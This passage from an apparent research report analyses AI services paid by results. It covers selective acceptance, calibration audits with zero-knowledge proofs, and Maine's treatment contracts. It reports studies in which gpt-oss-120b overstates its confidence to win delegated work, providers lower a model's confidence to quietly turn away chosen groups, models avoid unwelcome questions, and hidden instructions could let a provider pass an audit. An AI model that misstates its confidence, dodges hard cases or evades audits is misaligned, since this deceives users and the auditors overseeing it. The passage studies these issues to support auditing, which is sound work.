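Barkan and colleagues found that each model behaves roughly as if it had a cut-off, accepting a contract when its estimated chance of success is above the cut-off and declining when it is below. If many estimates lie just above the cut-off, a small drop in confidence pushes many of them below it, and the acceptance rate falls sharply. Someone who cared only about average profit would set the cut-off at 50%. The models' cut-offs were higher, which economists call risk aversion.

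The published figures also reveal how often the accepted contracts succeeded. Let *a* be coverage and *s* the success rate on accepted contracts. A share *as* of all offers earns a dollar and a share *a*(1 − *s*) loses one, so

profit per offer = *as* − *a*(1 − *s*) = *a*(2*s* − 1).

Solving for *s* gives *s* = (1 + profit/*a*)/2. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts but made almost no profit, so its *s* was about 50%, no better than accepting at random. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a coverage of 50%, so each cent of profit per offer adds one percentage point to *s*. The paper shows the profits only in a plot, but a profit of 10 cents per offer would mean a success rate of 60%, and 20 cents would mean 70%.

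In an earlier post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), the same researchers calculated what GPT-4.1 could earn if a person chose its cut-off. Taking its estimates at face value meant accepting every task and breaking even, while the best cut-off earned about 10 cents per offer. GPT-4.1's estimates therefore contained some information about which tasks it could solve, but its overconfidence kept it from using that information. A vendor with records of past results could correct for the overconfidence without the model having to learn anything.

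### How far selection can raise a success rate

The usual measure of how well confidence separates successes from failures is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives confidence scores of 90%, 80% and 60% to three tasks it can solve, and 85% and 50% to two it can't. The solvable task has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs of a solvable and an unsolvable task, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model can be badly overconfident and still have a high AUROC.

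A low AUROC limits what selection can achieve, because the model declines many tasks it would have solved and keeps many it will fail. The table shows this for a pool in which half the tasks are solvable, as in the contract experiment. It assumes that confidence scores for solvable and unsolvable tasks follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Success rate when accepting the best-looking 50% | Profit per offer at 50% coverage | Success rate when accepting the best-looking 20% |
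|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | $0.00 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 57% | $0.07 | 62% |
| 0.7 | 64% | $0.14 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 72% | $0.22 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 82% | $0.32 | 96% |

At an AUROC of 0.6, a model that declines four tasks in five raises its success rate on the tasks it accepts by only 12 points, while the share of all tasks it completes successfully drops from 50% to about 12%. A buyer who tracks coverage would notice that many refusals long before the reported success rate looked suspicious.

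Small gains are also hard to measure. With 512 sequences and half the contracts accepted, chance alone moves the average profit at a given position by up to about 6 cents in either direction 95% of the time. An AUROC of 0.6 would produce a gain of 7 cents, barely outside that range.

In the opening 1,000-case example, the provider could always tell an easy case from a hard one, and it raised its success rate from 70% to 83%. Even that provider has an AUROC of 0.79 for predicting success, because some easy cases fail and some hard ones succeed.

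Language models' stated confidence often does worse. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked four models multiple-choice questions and then asked how confident they were in their answers. Confidence given as a number from 0 to 100 predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68. A measure based on the probabilities the model assigns internally to each answer option did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. A provider that runs its own model can read those probabilities, so it may be able to select tasks better than the model's stated confidence would allow. However, the probabilities are straightforward to interpret only when the model picks from a short list of options without reasoning at length first, and few paid tasks are like that.

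Kumaran then showed each model its own answer and let it commit to the answer or say "I don't know". The models withheld between 6% and 83% of their answers, depending on the model and the question set. They always withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, but by only 3 to 22 percentage points. If a model is right 60% of the time and withholds half its answers, gaps of that size would raise its success rate to between 61% and 71%. A model's stated confidence was usually a better predictor of whether it would withhold an answer than of whether the answer was right. So a model can decline consistently without declining the cases it would get wrong.

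The contract experiment probably makes selection look easier than it is in ordinary work. Barkan and colleagues left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed, which are presumably the hardest to judge. But the models had to decide without reasoning first, which may have lowered their scores. Barkan and colleagues imposed this restriction because a model that reasons at length can solve a short programming task before it answers yes or no.

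An agent could instead start every task and give up on the ones that go badly. Barkan and colleagues tested how well this might work on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software repairs, by asking ten models to estimate their chance of success again after every step. Only four of the ten models gave estimates after finishing that separated successes from failures significantly better than their estimates after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models quickly became confident on repairs they went on to complete, but their confidence also rose slowly on the ones they failed. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others. An agent that relied on such estimates would often keep working on repairs it was going to fail.

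### What happens when the stakes change

Every contract in the experiment paid the same dollar amount and carried the same penalty. The results therefore show that some models can be selective and that they respond to experience, but they don't show how a model responds to a new incentive. The instructions also told the models to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed". A model that followed this instruction would have been selective even if the payments had no effect on its choices.

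To test how a model responds to incentives, a researcher could randomly assign each sequence a penalty of $1 or $3 for failure and keep the wording otherwise identical. If *p* is the chance of success and *f* is the penalty in dollars, accepting pays on average when *p* − *f*(1 − *p*) is above zero. The break-even chance of success is therefore *f*/(1 + *f*), which is 50% for a $1 penalty and 75% for a $3 penalty.

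Suppose a model is offered equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable tasks, and at the lower penalty it accepts 80% of the solvable ones and 60% of the unsolvable ones. Its coverage is 70% and its success rate is 57% (80 out of 140). If the higher penalty cuts the acceptance rates to 70% and 30%, coverage falls to 50% and the success rate rises to 70%, which would be selective acceptance caused by the incentive. If both acceptance rates instead fall by a quarter, to 60% and 45%, the success rate stays at 57% and the model has only become more cautious.

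The cleanest comparison uses the first contract in each sequence. A model that faces the higher penalty accepts less often, so by the later contracts it has seen fewer failures, and its experience differs as well as its incentive. The model should also be the same under both penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes such a test, which changes the penalty for errors without training the model further. Any change in how often the model abstains is then a response to the penalty rather than a habit learned in training.

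Existing results suggest that a penalty in the prompt would hardly change how many models behave. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain, and asked them to maximize their expected score. A control condition had no penalty. The question sets covered school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Yet abstention stayed near zero at every level, and the share of wrong answers barely changed. When the penalty is 25, a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time loses an average of 1.6 points per question, while one that never answers scores zero.

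Those models almost never abstained, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down half its contracts and some of Kumaran's models withheld most of their answers. The difference may come from how the researchers posed the choice. Barkan and Kumaran both made the decision a separate step with its own yes-or-no question, and Barkan's models also saw their losses mount. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, the model had to abstain in the place where it would normally answer. If this explanation is right, an AI service that asks its model "Can you handle this case?" before starting has more scope to accept cases selectively than one that just passes the case to the model. Nobody appears to have compared the two formats using the same tasks and penalties.

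A promised reward can change which task a model picks. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose one task from each pair and carry it out. When the researchers promised $1,000 for success on one task, the models became substantially more likely to choose it. A threat of punishment had a similar effect. The models strongly avoided a task labelled as "likely too difficult for you", but the label also included a statement that effort was pointless, so it's unclear which part caused the avoidance.

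Promises and threats did not consistently improve the work itself. This suggests that a reward can change a model's choice of task more readily than the quality of its work, which would worry a buyer who pays for success. But the experiment offered money regardless of a task's difficulty, so it doesn't show that paying for success makes models prefer easy tasks. The five models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also old. To test for a preference for easy tasks, a researcher could offer a model an easy task and a hard one together, and randomly assign it a flat fee or a fee for success.

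### Scores that reward or punish guessing

Developers train models to score well, so a model can respond to a reward without reading about it. Most training and testing has favoured answering everything. Kalai and colleagues argued in OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that grading answers only as right or wrong rewards a confident guess over an honest "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four widely used tests of knowledge, common sense, programming and mathematics are graded this way, with no credit for abstaining. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average, while an abstention earns nothing.

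Accuracy on such a test is the share of all questions answered correctly, so it is an overall success rate. Training for accuracy pushes coverage towards 100%, whereas a service that sells itself on its reported success rate has an incentive to lower coverage. Training for accuracy may partly explain why models so rarely abstained in *Honesty over Accuracy*.

Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 30 right. A second model declines 50 of the questions and gets 28 right and 22 wrong. The first has higher accuracy on the whole test, 30% compared with 28%, but the second is right on 56% of the questions it attempts. Declining questions is selective acceptance by definition, yet most users would prefer the second model, because it gives up two correct answers to avoid 48 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than one twenty-fourth as much harm as a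 right answer does good.

Kalai and colleagues proposed penalizing errors, giving abstentions zero or partial credit, and telling the model how answers are scored. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores zero, the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). This is the same break-even rule as in the contract experiment, with λ as the penalty. With a one-point penalty, the first model in the test above scores −40 and the second scores +6.

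*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows how training with this rule can go wrong. The paper models the decision to answer as a gate that opens with probability p. If the model starts by answering nearly everything and loses points on average, training lowers p for every task. The size of each further correction is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the model then gets very little signal to start answering again. Developers usually add a training term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but this pull weakens in the same way. The model drifts towards answering nothing and can stay there for a very long time.

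A company that penalized errors in training could end up with a model that refuses easy and hard questions alike. Coverage would fall sharply, but the success rate on accepted cases would not necessarily improve. A buyer who saw only the drop in coverage might accuse the vendor of avoiding hard cases, when in fact the training had failed. The buyer could distinguish the two by comparing how often the model refuses cases known to be easy and cases known to be hard.

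### Simulated markets with different pay

In a simulated market, researchers can change the payment rule while keeping the workers and tasks the same. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) introduces one such market, called AI-Work. Each agent has a public rating for each type of job, and in each round it either bids for jobs or trains one of its skills. Under a flat fee, an agent that wins a job at price *x* receives *x* however well it performs. Under performance-linked pay, it receives *xy*, where *y* is a quality score between 0 and 1. Switching to performance-linked pay led agents to train more over time and raised the market's overall utility.

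Payment by results is meant to make agents invest in doing better work, as these agents did. But an agent paid *xy* also gains by choosing jobs on which it expects a high score. Chiu and colleagues describe the effect on training and utility, but not whether agents became choosier about jobs. Higher utility could in principle come from better skills, better matching or both.

Under either kind of pay, ratings give agents another reason to be choosy. With the settings that Chiu and colleagues use to validate their market, one complete failure after a long perfect run lowers an agent's rating for that type of job by 13 percentage points. If the typical rating in the market is 50%, the agent must then cut its price by about 20% to stay as attractive to clients. The comparison in AI-Work is therefore between ratings alone and ratings combined with pay. A market without ratings would be a better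 baseline for measuring how payment affects which jobs agents choose.

*Diagon* simulates a market that divides each task's reward by its success rate, so harder tasks have higher rewards. The reward goes to the agent that posts the task, which hires a contractor through sealed bids. The contractor therefore benefits from the higher reward only if it bids more for hard tasks. It is guaranteed half of its bid, and the poster decides how much of the other half to pay after inspecting the result.

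The guarantee alone reduces what a contractor loses by failing. Suppose the poster pays the full price for a success and half for a failure. At a price of $1, a task with a 90% chance of success brings in 95 cents on average, and one with a 40% chance brings in 70 cents. Without the guarantee, the figures would be 90 and 40 cents. If the price of the hard task rises in proportion to its reward, to $2.25, it brings in about $1.58 on average, though the work costs the same. The two rules together could overcorrect and make contractors prefer hard tasks, which they would have little reason to do well.

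When a task attracts no bids, *Diagon* raises its reward repeatedly until an agent accepts it. This could help a buyer who can't measure difficulty in advance, because refusals would push up the price. It could also encourage agents to wait for a higher offer, especially when few compete. If a buyer had only one vendor, that vendor could refuse ordinary cases until they paid as much as hard ones.

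None of *Diagon*'s experiments removes the adjustment for difficulty or the rising rewards, so their effect on the avoidance of hard tasks remains untested. Posters in the market recognized excellent work and obvious failures, but their payments for poor to middling work had little relation to its score, and they underpaid for 14% of adequate work. If difficult tasks more often produce work that is hard to judge, contractors would have another reason to avoid them.

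### Avoiding tasks without any payment

Language models also prefer some tasks to others when nobody offers them money. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task and then perform the one they chose. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, writing numbers as Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically), and three were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. At the same output length, the models tended to pick the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones.

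More capable models generally showed a larger gap. The correlation between the gap and a general index of ability was 0.83 among nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among nine that did not reason first. The weaker correlation could be due to chance in such a small group. Wang and colleagues measured effort by the amount of text produced, which they concede may miss other kinds of effort.

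In another test, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect implies that a model choosing between such a question and an otherwise similar one would pick the first only about one time in seven. A request for a refund that company policy rules out is a question of this kind. A customer-service agent that could hand over such conversations might do so under any pricing plan. Those customers are also likely to leave unsatisfied, so the handovers could raise the resolution rate just as deliberate selection would.

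An aversion to tedious work could instead lead a model to decline easy tasks. Converting a list of temperatures, for example, is dull but probably easy for a capable model. A service paid for results has good reason to keep such jobs, since an agent that passed them to staff would lose likely successes. If an auditor finds a model refusing tedious work that it would likely have done successfully, that is some evidence that the payment rule is not the cause.

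These experiments forced models to choose between two tasks, whereas an agent at work usually faces a single case that it can accept or decline. They still show why an auditor needs to know what a model avoided before the payment changed. If the same model serves customers before and after a new contract, an aversion unrelated to pay should appear in both periods and cancel out of the comparison. Upgrading the model when the contract starts would make this comparison unreliable, because the aversion may grow with the model's abilities.

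## Models that misstate their confidence

"The model wasn't confident enough" is a hard excuse for a buyer to dispute. It is often true, and the buyer can test it only by checking whether the model's confidence scores are accurate. Suppose an agent declines any case where its confidence is below 70%. If it always gives billing disputes a score of 60%, it will decline all of them under that rule, whether or not it would have handled them well.

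*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider can deliberately lower a model's confidence on a chosen type of case without making its answers less accurate. In the paper's example, a lender wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them, so it labels them "uncertain" and puts them through long reviews until they give up. An audit that only measures accuracy would not detect this.

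### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit that tests calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of success. A calibrated model is right on four out of five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The auditor assembles a reference dataset of cases with known answers and records the model's answer and confidence for each one. The auditor then sorts the cases into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. On a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, the bins of a calibrated model lie along the diagonal. Invented uncertainty puts a bin above the diagonal, because the model is right more often than its confidence implies.

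The expected calibration error (ECE) combines the gaps into one number:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |accₘ − confₘ|.

Here *n*ₘ is the number of cases in bin *m*, *N* is the number in the whole reference set, and accₘ and confₘ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The auditor also chooses a tolerance, because no real model is perfectly calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues suggest 0.01 to 0.03 for the ECE, with stricter limits where errors are dangerous and looser ones where the data are complex.

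Suppose a reference set has 1,000 cases, and someone has pushed the model's confidence down to 60% on 100 of them.

| Average confidence | Cases | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap | Added to the ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 475 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 400 | 320 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The model understates its chances by 30 percentage points on a tenth of the cases, but the ECE is only 0.03, at the top of the suggested range. ECE averages the gaps over all cases, so the auditor has to check the gap in each bin. The full procedure does this and fails a model if the gap in any bin exceeds the tolerance.

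Testing every bin requires a lot of data. If a bin holds 100 cases and the model's true accuracy on them is 80%, the measured accuracy will be off by more than three points about 40% of the time by chance. A model that states its confidence accurately would therefore probably fail a test with a tolerance of 0.03 if it had several such bins. Reducing the risk to about 5% for one bin takes around 700 cases.

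Opposite errors can also cancel out within a bin. If the 0.60 bin in the table held another 100 cases and the model was right on only 30 of them, the bin's overall accuracy would be 60% and the gap would disappear. The auditor would find both errors by splitting the bin by type of case.

Inventing uncertainty this way doesn't improve the reported success rate. If the service in the table declines every case below 70% confidence, it keeps 900 cases and succeeds in 795 of them, or 88.3%, compared with 88.5% if it had accepted all 1,000. A provider paid per success would therefore need another reason to do this. The most likely reason is cost, since a long conversation with many steps can cost more than its expected fee even when success is likely.

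### Proving where the scores came from

The provider may not want to hand over its model, and the auditor has no reason to trust scores that the provider reports. A zero-knowledge proof addresses both concerns by letting one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data.

The provider first commits to a model so that nobody can swap it later. For each reference case, the provider proves that the committed model produced the answer and the confidence score. It then proves which bin each case belongs in and keeps hidden totals of the cases, confidence scores and correct answers in each bin. Finally, it proves whether every bin is within the tolerance, and the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

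Proving that the provider ran the model correctly would not be enough, because a correctly run model can still misstate its confidence. The calibration test checks for this distortion, and the proof stops the provider from making up scores to pass the test.

A single pass-or-fail result keeps the model secret but gives little information about what went wrong. Both a language model with invented uncertainty and one that is overconfident without any tampering can fail this audit. Rabanser and colleagues advise treating a failure as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of manipulation. An auditor could learn more if the provider agreed to reveal whether accuracy in the failing bin was above or below confidence.

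The sealed model also has to be the one that serves customers. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proofs on commercial language-model services, has the provider fix the model's weights by publishing a commitment to them, and checks later proofs against that commitment. But a language model's answers also depend on its instructions. A provider that adds hidden instructions to customers' cases and not to the reference cases could pass an audit that provides little evidence about the live service.

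Such proofs used to be too slow for language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, with an earlier system, zkLLM. The paper's own protocol takes only milliseconds, but each proof includes some of the model's weights. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter and token. At that speed, a 1,000-token case on a model with 32 billion parameters would take 15 to 24 seconds, and a reference set of 1,000 such cases would take four to seven hours. *Sable* does not yet keep the model secret, but it reports similar proving times per active parameter for FlashProve, a rival system that does.

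### Results on five datasets

Rabanser and colleagues tested the audit on five datasets. In each, they chose one group of cases and lowered a model's confidence on that group. The models were small classifiers, which pick from a fixed list of answers, rather than language models. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every test.

| What the model predicts | Targeted cases | Share of all cases | ECE before | ECE after | Gap in the targeted bin |
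|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of an artificial data point | One region of the data | 5.3% | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.37 |
| Type of object in a photo (CIFAR-100) | Willow trees | 1.0% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.58 |
| Age group from a face (UTKFace) | White men | 22.9% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Loan repayment (Credit) | People under 35 with low credit scores seeking home-improvement loans | 2.2% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.11 |
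| Income over $50,000 (Adult) | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.09 |

The ECE rose in every test, but no single tolerance works for all five. With a tolerance of 0.03, the ECE of both manipulated models in the last two rows would pass, while the three untouched models in the other rows would fail. A tolerance of 0.02 correctly separates the manipulated loan and income models from the untouched ones, but still fails the untouched models in the other three tests. An auditor would need to know what level of error is normal for that kind of data, or to have measured the model before the incentives changed.

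The willow result also makes the average look more sensitive than it is. Moving one case to a different bin can change the ECE by at most 2/*N*, so willows, which are 1% of the cases, can raise it by at most 0.02. It rose by nearly 0.12, so most of the rise must come from other photos, and the manipulation was not confined to willows. The 0.58 gap in the targeted bin is better evidence of what happened to the willows.

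A milder distortion is harder to find. At the mildest setting the researchers tried, the gap in the targeted bin fell to 0.12 for the willow photos and 0.04 for the loans. The willow model's ECE was 0.068, almost the same as before the manipulation. But a milder distortion is also less useful to a dishonest provider, because the confidence scores of targeted and ordinary cases overlap more. On the face photos, this overlap rose from 11% to 91%, so a cut-off on confidence could no longer single out white men.

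The audit can also miss the most extreme distortion. At the strongest setting, the willow model's accuracy on willows fell from 92% to 6%. Its low confidence was now justified, so the ECE was an unremarkable 0.070. Measuring accuracy on willows would reveal the problem immediately, so a buyer needs both tests.

Neither test works if the reference data leave out the affected cases. Detection became steadily less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted cases from the reference set. The reference data can also contain too few of these cases by accident when the affected type is rare. If 10 such cases have a stated confidence of 60% and the model gets nine right, the result is suspicious but not conclusive, since a well-calibrated model would do at least that well about 5% of the time. With 90 correct out of 100, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

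The provider could supply the reference cases more cheaply than the auditor, but then the auditor would have to trust the provider to include the awkward ones. The time the proof takes also limits how many cases an auditor can use. On a laptop, it would take about an hour for the 9,000 loan cases and 18 days for the 4,741 face photos, at an estimated 333 seconds per photo.

### What a calibrated service can still decline

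A service can select easy cases even if its confidence scores are accurate. Suppose the service in the opening 1,000-case example reports 90% confidence on the 600 easy cases and 40% on the 400 hard ones. Both figures match its success rates, so the ECE is zero. If the service declines every case below 50%, it turns away all the hard cases and still passes the audit.

The audit detects invented uncertainty, but it does not test whether the service should have declined a genuinely hard case. The provider could raise its cut-off from 30% to 50% on the day a new contract begins, and coverage would fall by 40 percentage points without any change in the model or its calibration. A buyer could make refusals checkable by writing the cut-off into the contract and requiring a confidence score for every offered case, including those the service declines. The audit would then test the scores, and the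 buyer could use the log to check whether the refusals followed the agreed rule.

A well-calibrated model may also be unable to tell easy cases from hard ones. A model that gives every case 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores provide no basis for choosing among cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) shows that the usual methods of correcting confidence often leave the order of the scores unchanged. When they do, a service that always declines the lowest-scoring fifth of cases will decline the same cases as before. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, therefore treats ranking errors as a separate problem that calibration alone cannot fix.

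The audit depends on the model being well calibrated to begin with, and an overconfident model can reverse the result. For example, a model might report 95% confidence for every customer but be right only 75% of the time. If someone lowers its confidence to 75% for customers in one region, the scores for that region become accurate. A service with a cut-off of 80% would then decline all of those customers, and the audit would flag only the scores of the customers it accepts.

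### Overstating confidence to get the work

A provider that earns a fee whenever a customer hands over a task has the opposite incentive, to overstate its confidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do a task herself or delegate it to an AI agent. In the paper's experiment, a completed task is worth $1.00 to her, doing it herself takes 50 cents' worth of effort and always works, and delegating it costs 10 cents. Delegating is better for her if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. The agent knows that its chance is either 85% or 15% and reports one of these figures.

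The agent collects its fee even when it fails, as HubSpot did when it charged per conversation. If the agent were paid the 10 cents only on success, a bluff on a hard task would still bring in 1.5 cents on average, so payment by results discourages overstatement only when an attempt costs more than that.

Reputation is the main restraint on the agent in the model. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she learns from results only when she delegates. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of their two-round game. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent could bluff without losing her trust.

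How much an agent loses by bluffing depends on how much the user trusts it. If she would delegate again even after a failure, the agent loses nothing and should always bluff. If one failure would end her trust, bluffing on a hard task gains the agent today's fee but has an 85% chance of losing tomorrow's. Let δ be the weight the agent puts on today's fee and 1 − δ the weight on tomorrow's. The agent should then bluff every time if δ > 0.85(1 − δ), or δ > 46%, and only some of the time if δ is lower. A strong reputation can therefore encourage an agent to misstate its confidence, because the user is more willing to delegate again after a failure.

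Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, play the agent. They told it the true chance of success for each task, so a false report could not be due to ignorance. They created 100 settings by varying the user's beliefs about the agent and the weight on today's fee. In each setting, they presented easy and hard tasks 20 times each. Before choosing a report, the model had to estimate what each option would earn in both rounds.

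The model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. How often it bluffed on hard tasks varied with the weight given to today's fee. In theory, an agent may also understate its confidence to avoid being tested, but the model understated its confidence on only about 2% of easy tasks.

| Effect of a failure on the user's trust | δ = 5% | δ = 25% | δ = 45% | δ = 65% | Rate in theory |
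|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She would still delegate | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% | 100% throughout |
| She would stop delegating | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% | 57% on average up to δ = 45%, then 100% |

The rate rose at the highest weight in both rows, although in theory it should change only in the second. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model underestimated how secure its reputation was. The model also estimated, on average, a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a confident report, in settings where she was certain to do so. A model with a more accurate view of the user might bluff more.

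The value of a confident report depends heavily on who makes it. In the experiment's setup, an able agent gets easy tasks 80% of the time and a weak one 20%. At the measured rates, a report of 85% from an able agent means a 76% chance of success, so the user should still delegate. If a weak agent bluffed equally often, the same report would mean only 36%. (In a smaller test with different wording, the model bluffed 11 points less often when told that it was the weak agent, which would raise this figure to about 40%.)

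Arghal and colleagues estimate that a user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of what she would gain by delegating to an honest agent. About 71% of this loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so even a user who knows exactly how often the agent bluffs can't recover it. However, about two-thirds of the loss falls in the second round, where the researchers assumed that a strategic agent always bluffs and did not measure how often it does.

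The results depend on the instructions, which told the model that it was "strategic", that its reports need not be true and that it should maximize its payoff. With other wordings, the bluffing rate ranged from 62% to 86%. The experiment shows that one model will misstate its confidence when the instructions permit it and the payments reward it, but not how often a deployed service would do so without such instructions.

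In a second experiment, the researchers didn't tell the model its chance of success. They gave it multiple-choice maths questions, asking each one first outside the game and then as part of it.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Average confidence when right minus average when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
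| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence rose from about 10 points to 19, but nearly two-thirds of the increase came from less accurate answers rather than higher confidence. Arghal and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt but could not explain the drop in accuracy. On questions where the model gave a confidence below 60% when asked plainly, it reported at least 60% in the game 65% of the time. Some of these higher figures are probably due to regression to the mean, since asking plainly a second time would also tend to raise an unusually low figure.

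An auditor who asked these questions outside the game would have found only half the overconfidence that a user in the game faced. Sealing the model's weights would not have helped, because the same model gave both sets of answers. A calibration audit therefore has to reproduce the instructions and rewards that apply to paid work, or use cases that the agent can't distinguish from paid ones, such as by auditing paid cases at random.

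## Addiction treatment and job training paid by results

In July 1992, under new contracts, Maine began judging its addiction-treatment programmes by their results. Researchers could study what followed because they knew the date of the change and the programmes had already been sending the state a record of each publicly funded client. Another payer, which had not adopted the contracts, also covered some of the clients. No AI vendor seems to have published comparable records.

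### What Maine rewarded

Each year Maine gave nonprofit programmes a budget to treat clients who could not pay. Under the old contracts, a programme's revenue did not depend on how well its treatment worked. The new performance-based contracts tied future funding to past results. The Office of Substance Abuse, the state agency that paid, reviewed each organization once a year and could then make its contract more or less favourable. This arrangement resembles the renewal clause described earlier more than Fin's 99 cents, since the reward depended on a programme's whole record rather than on each client.

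The agency measured effectiveness (how clients fared), efficiency (whether a programme delivered the contracted amount of service) and service to groups it considered harder to treat. The last measure gave programmes some reason to accept difficult clients. Clinicians filled in a form for each client at admission and another at discharge, so the programmes themselves reported both the difficulty of their cases and the results.

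### Better treatment or better reports

The first evaluation, *Performance contracting for substance abuse treatment* (Commons, McGuire and Riordan, 1997), was favourable. It used the state's records from October 1989 to June 1994, covering nearly three years before the new contracts and two years after. Measured effectiveness improved. Efficiency also improved at agencies that relied heavily on state funding, as one would expect if the contracts were the cause. The indicators for hard-to-treat groups showed no relation to the contracts.

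The study had no comparison group outside the new contracts, so other changes in Maine around 1992 could have contributed to the improvement. Commons and colleagues call their evidence "tentative" and leave firmer conclusions to an analysis of individual clients.

A clinician can also improve a programme's record by reporting a better result than the client achieved. Lu (1999), in *Separating the True Effect from Gaming in Incentive‐Based Contracts in Health Care*, developed a method for dividing an apparent improvement into a true effect and a gaming effect. The underlying arithmetic is

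change in reported success = change in actual success + change in misreporting.

Suppose a programme reports that 50% of clients were abstinent at discharge before the contracts and 62% after. If the true figures were 48% and 52%, only four points of the 12-point rise are real, and the other eight come from more generous reporting. The state's records contain only the reported figures, so dividing the rise this way depends on assumptions about the true ones. Lu applied the method to addiction services from Maine's public providers and found evidence of gaming, which Lu describes as robust in most sensitivity analyses (repeat calculations under different assumptions).

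Lu and Ma (2006), in *Financial Incentives and Gaming in Alcohol Treatment*, compared what clinicians reported to the state with data from medical records for about 700 episodes of alcohol treatment between 1990 and 1995. Both sources gave the client's alcohol use at admission and discharge, so a disagreement between them is evidence of a misreport.

The contracts were associated with more gaming in this study too, according to a systematic review that graded all the Maine studies (Carlo, Benson and colleagues, 2020, *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health*). The comparison covers only alcohol and would miss any clinic that embellished both records, but it is stronger evidence than a division inferred from the state's records alone.

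### Who got into treatment

Shen (2003), in *Selection Incentives in a Performance-Based Contracting System*, examined whether programmes admitted different people. The study measured the severity of clients' addiction at admission rather than their success in treatment. A fall in severity would be evidence of selection, but it couldn't show whether the treatment had become better or worse.

The data cover outpatient programmes in fiscal years 1991 to 1995. Shen classed each client as "most severe" or not. She then compared clients whose treatment was paid for by the state's Office of Substance Abuse with clients on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The new contracts applied only to the Office's funding. After they began, the share of clients classed as most severe fell by 7 percent among those funded by the Office and rose by 2 percent among those on Medicaid.

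Difference-in-differences combines these changes. If *S* is the most-severe share among state-funded clients and *M* the share among Medicaid clients, the estimated effect is

(*S*after − *S*before) − (*M*after − *M*before).

The table gives values for the formula's four inputs. The starting levels are invented, and the changes are from Shen, interpreted here as percentage points.

| Share of clients classed as most severe | Before | After | Change |
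|---|---|---|---|
| State-funded clients | 40% | 33% | −7 points |
| Medicaid clients | 35% | 37% | +2 points |
| State-funded minus Medicaid | +5 points | −4 points | −9 points |

Data from the state-funded clients alone would give an estimate of −7 points. Severity rose by two points among Medicaid clients, and the method assumes it would have risen by the same amount among state-funded clients without the contracts, so the estimate becomes −9. The two groups don't need to start at the same level of severity.

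Shen's abstract doesn't specify whether the changes it reports are percentage points or proportional changes. If they are proportional, the state-funded share in the table falls from 40% to 37.2%, and the Medicaid share rises from 35% to 35.7%. The estimate then becomes −3.5 points, which is in the same direction but less than half as large.

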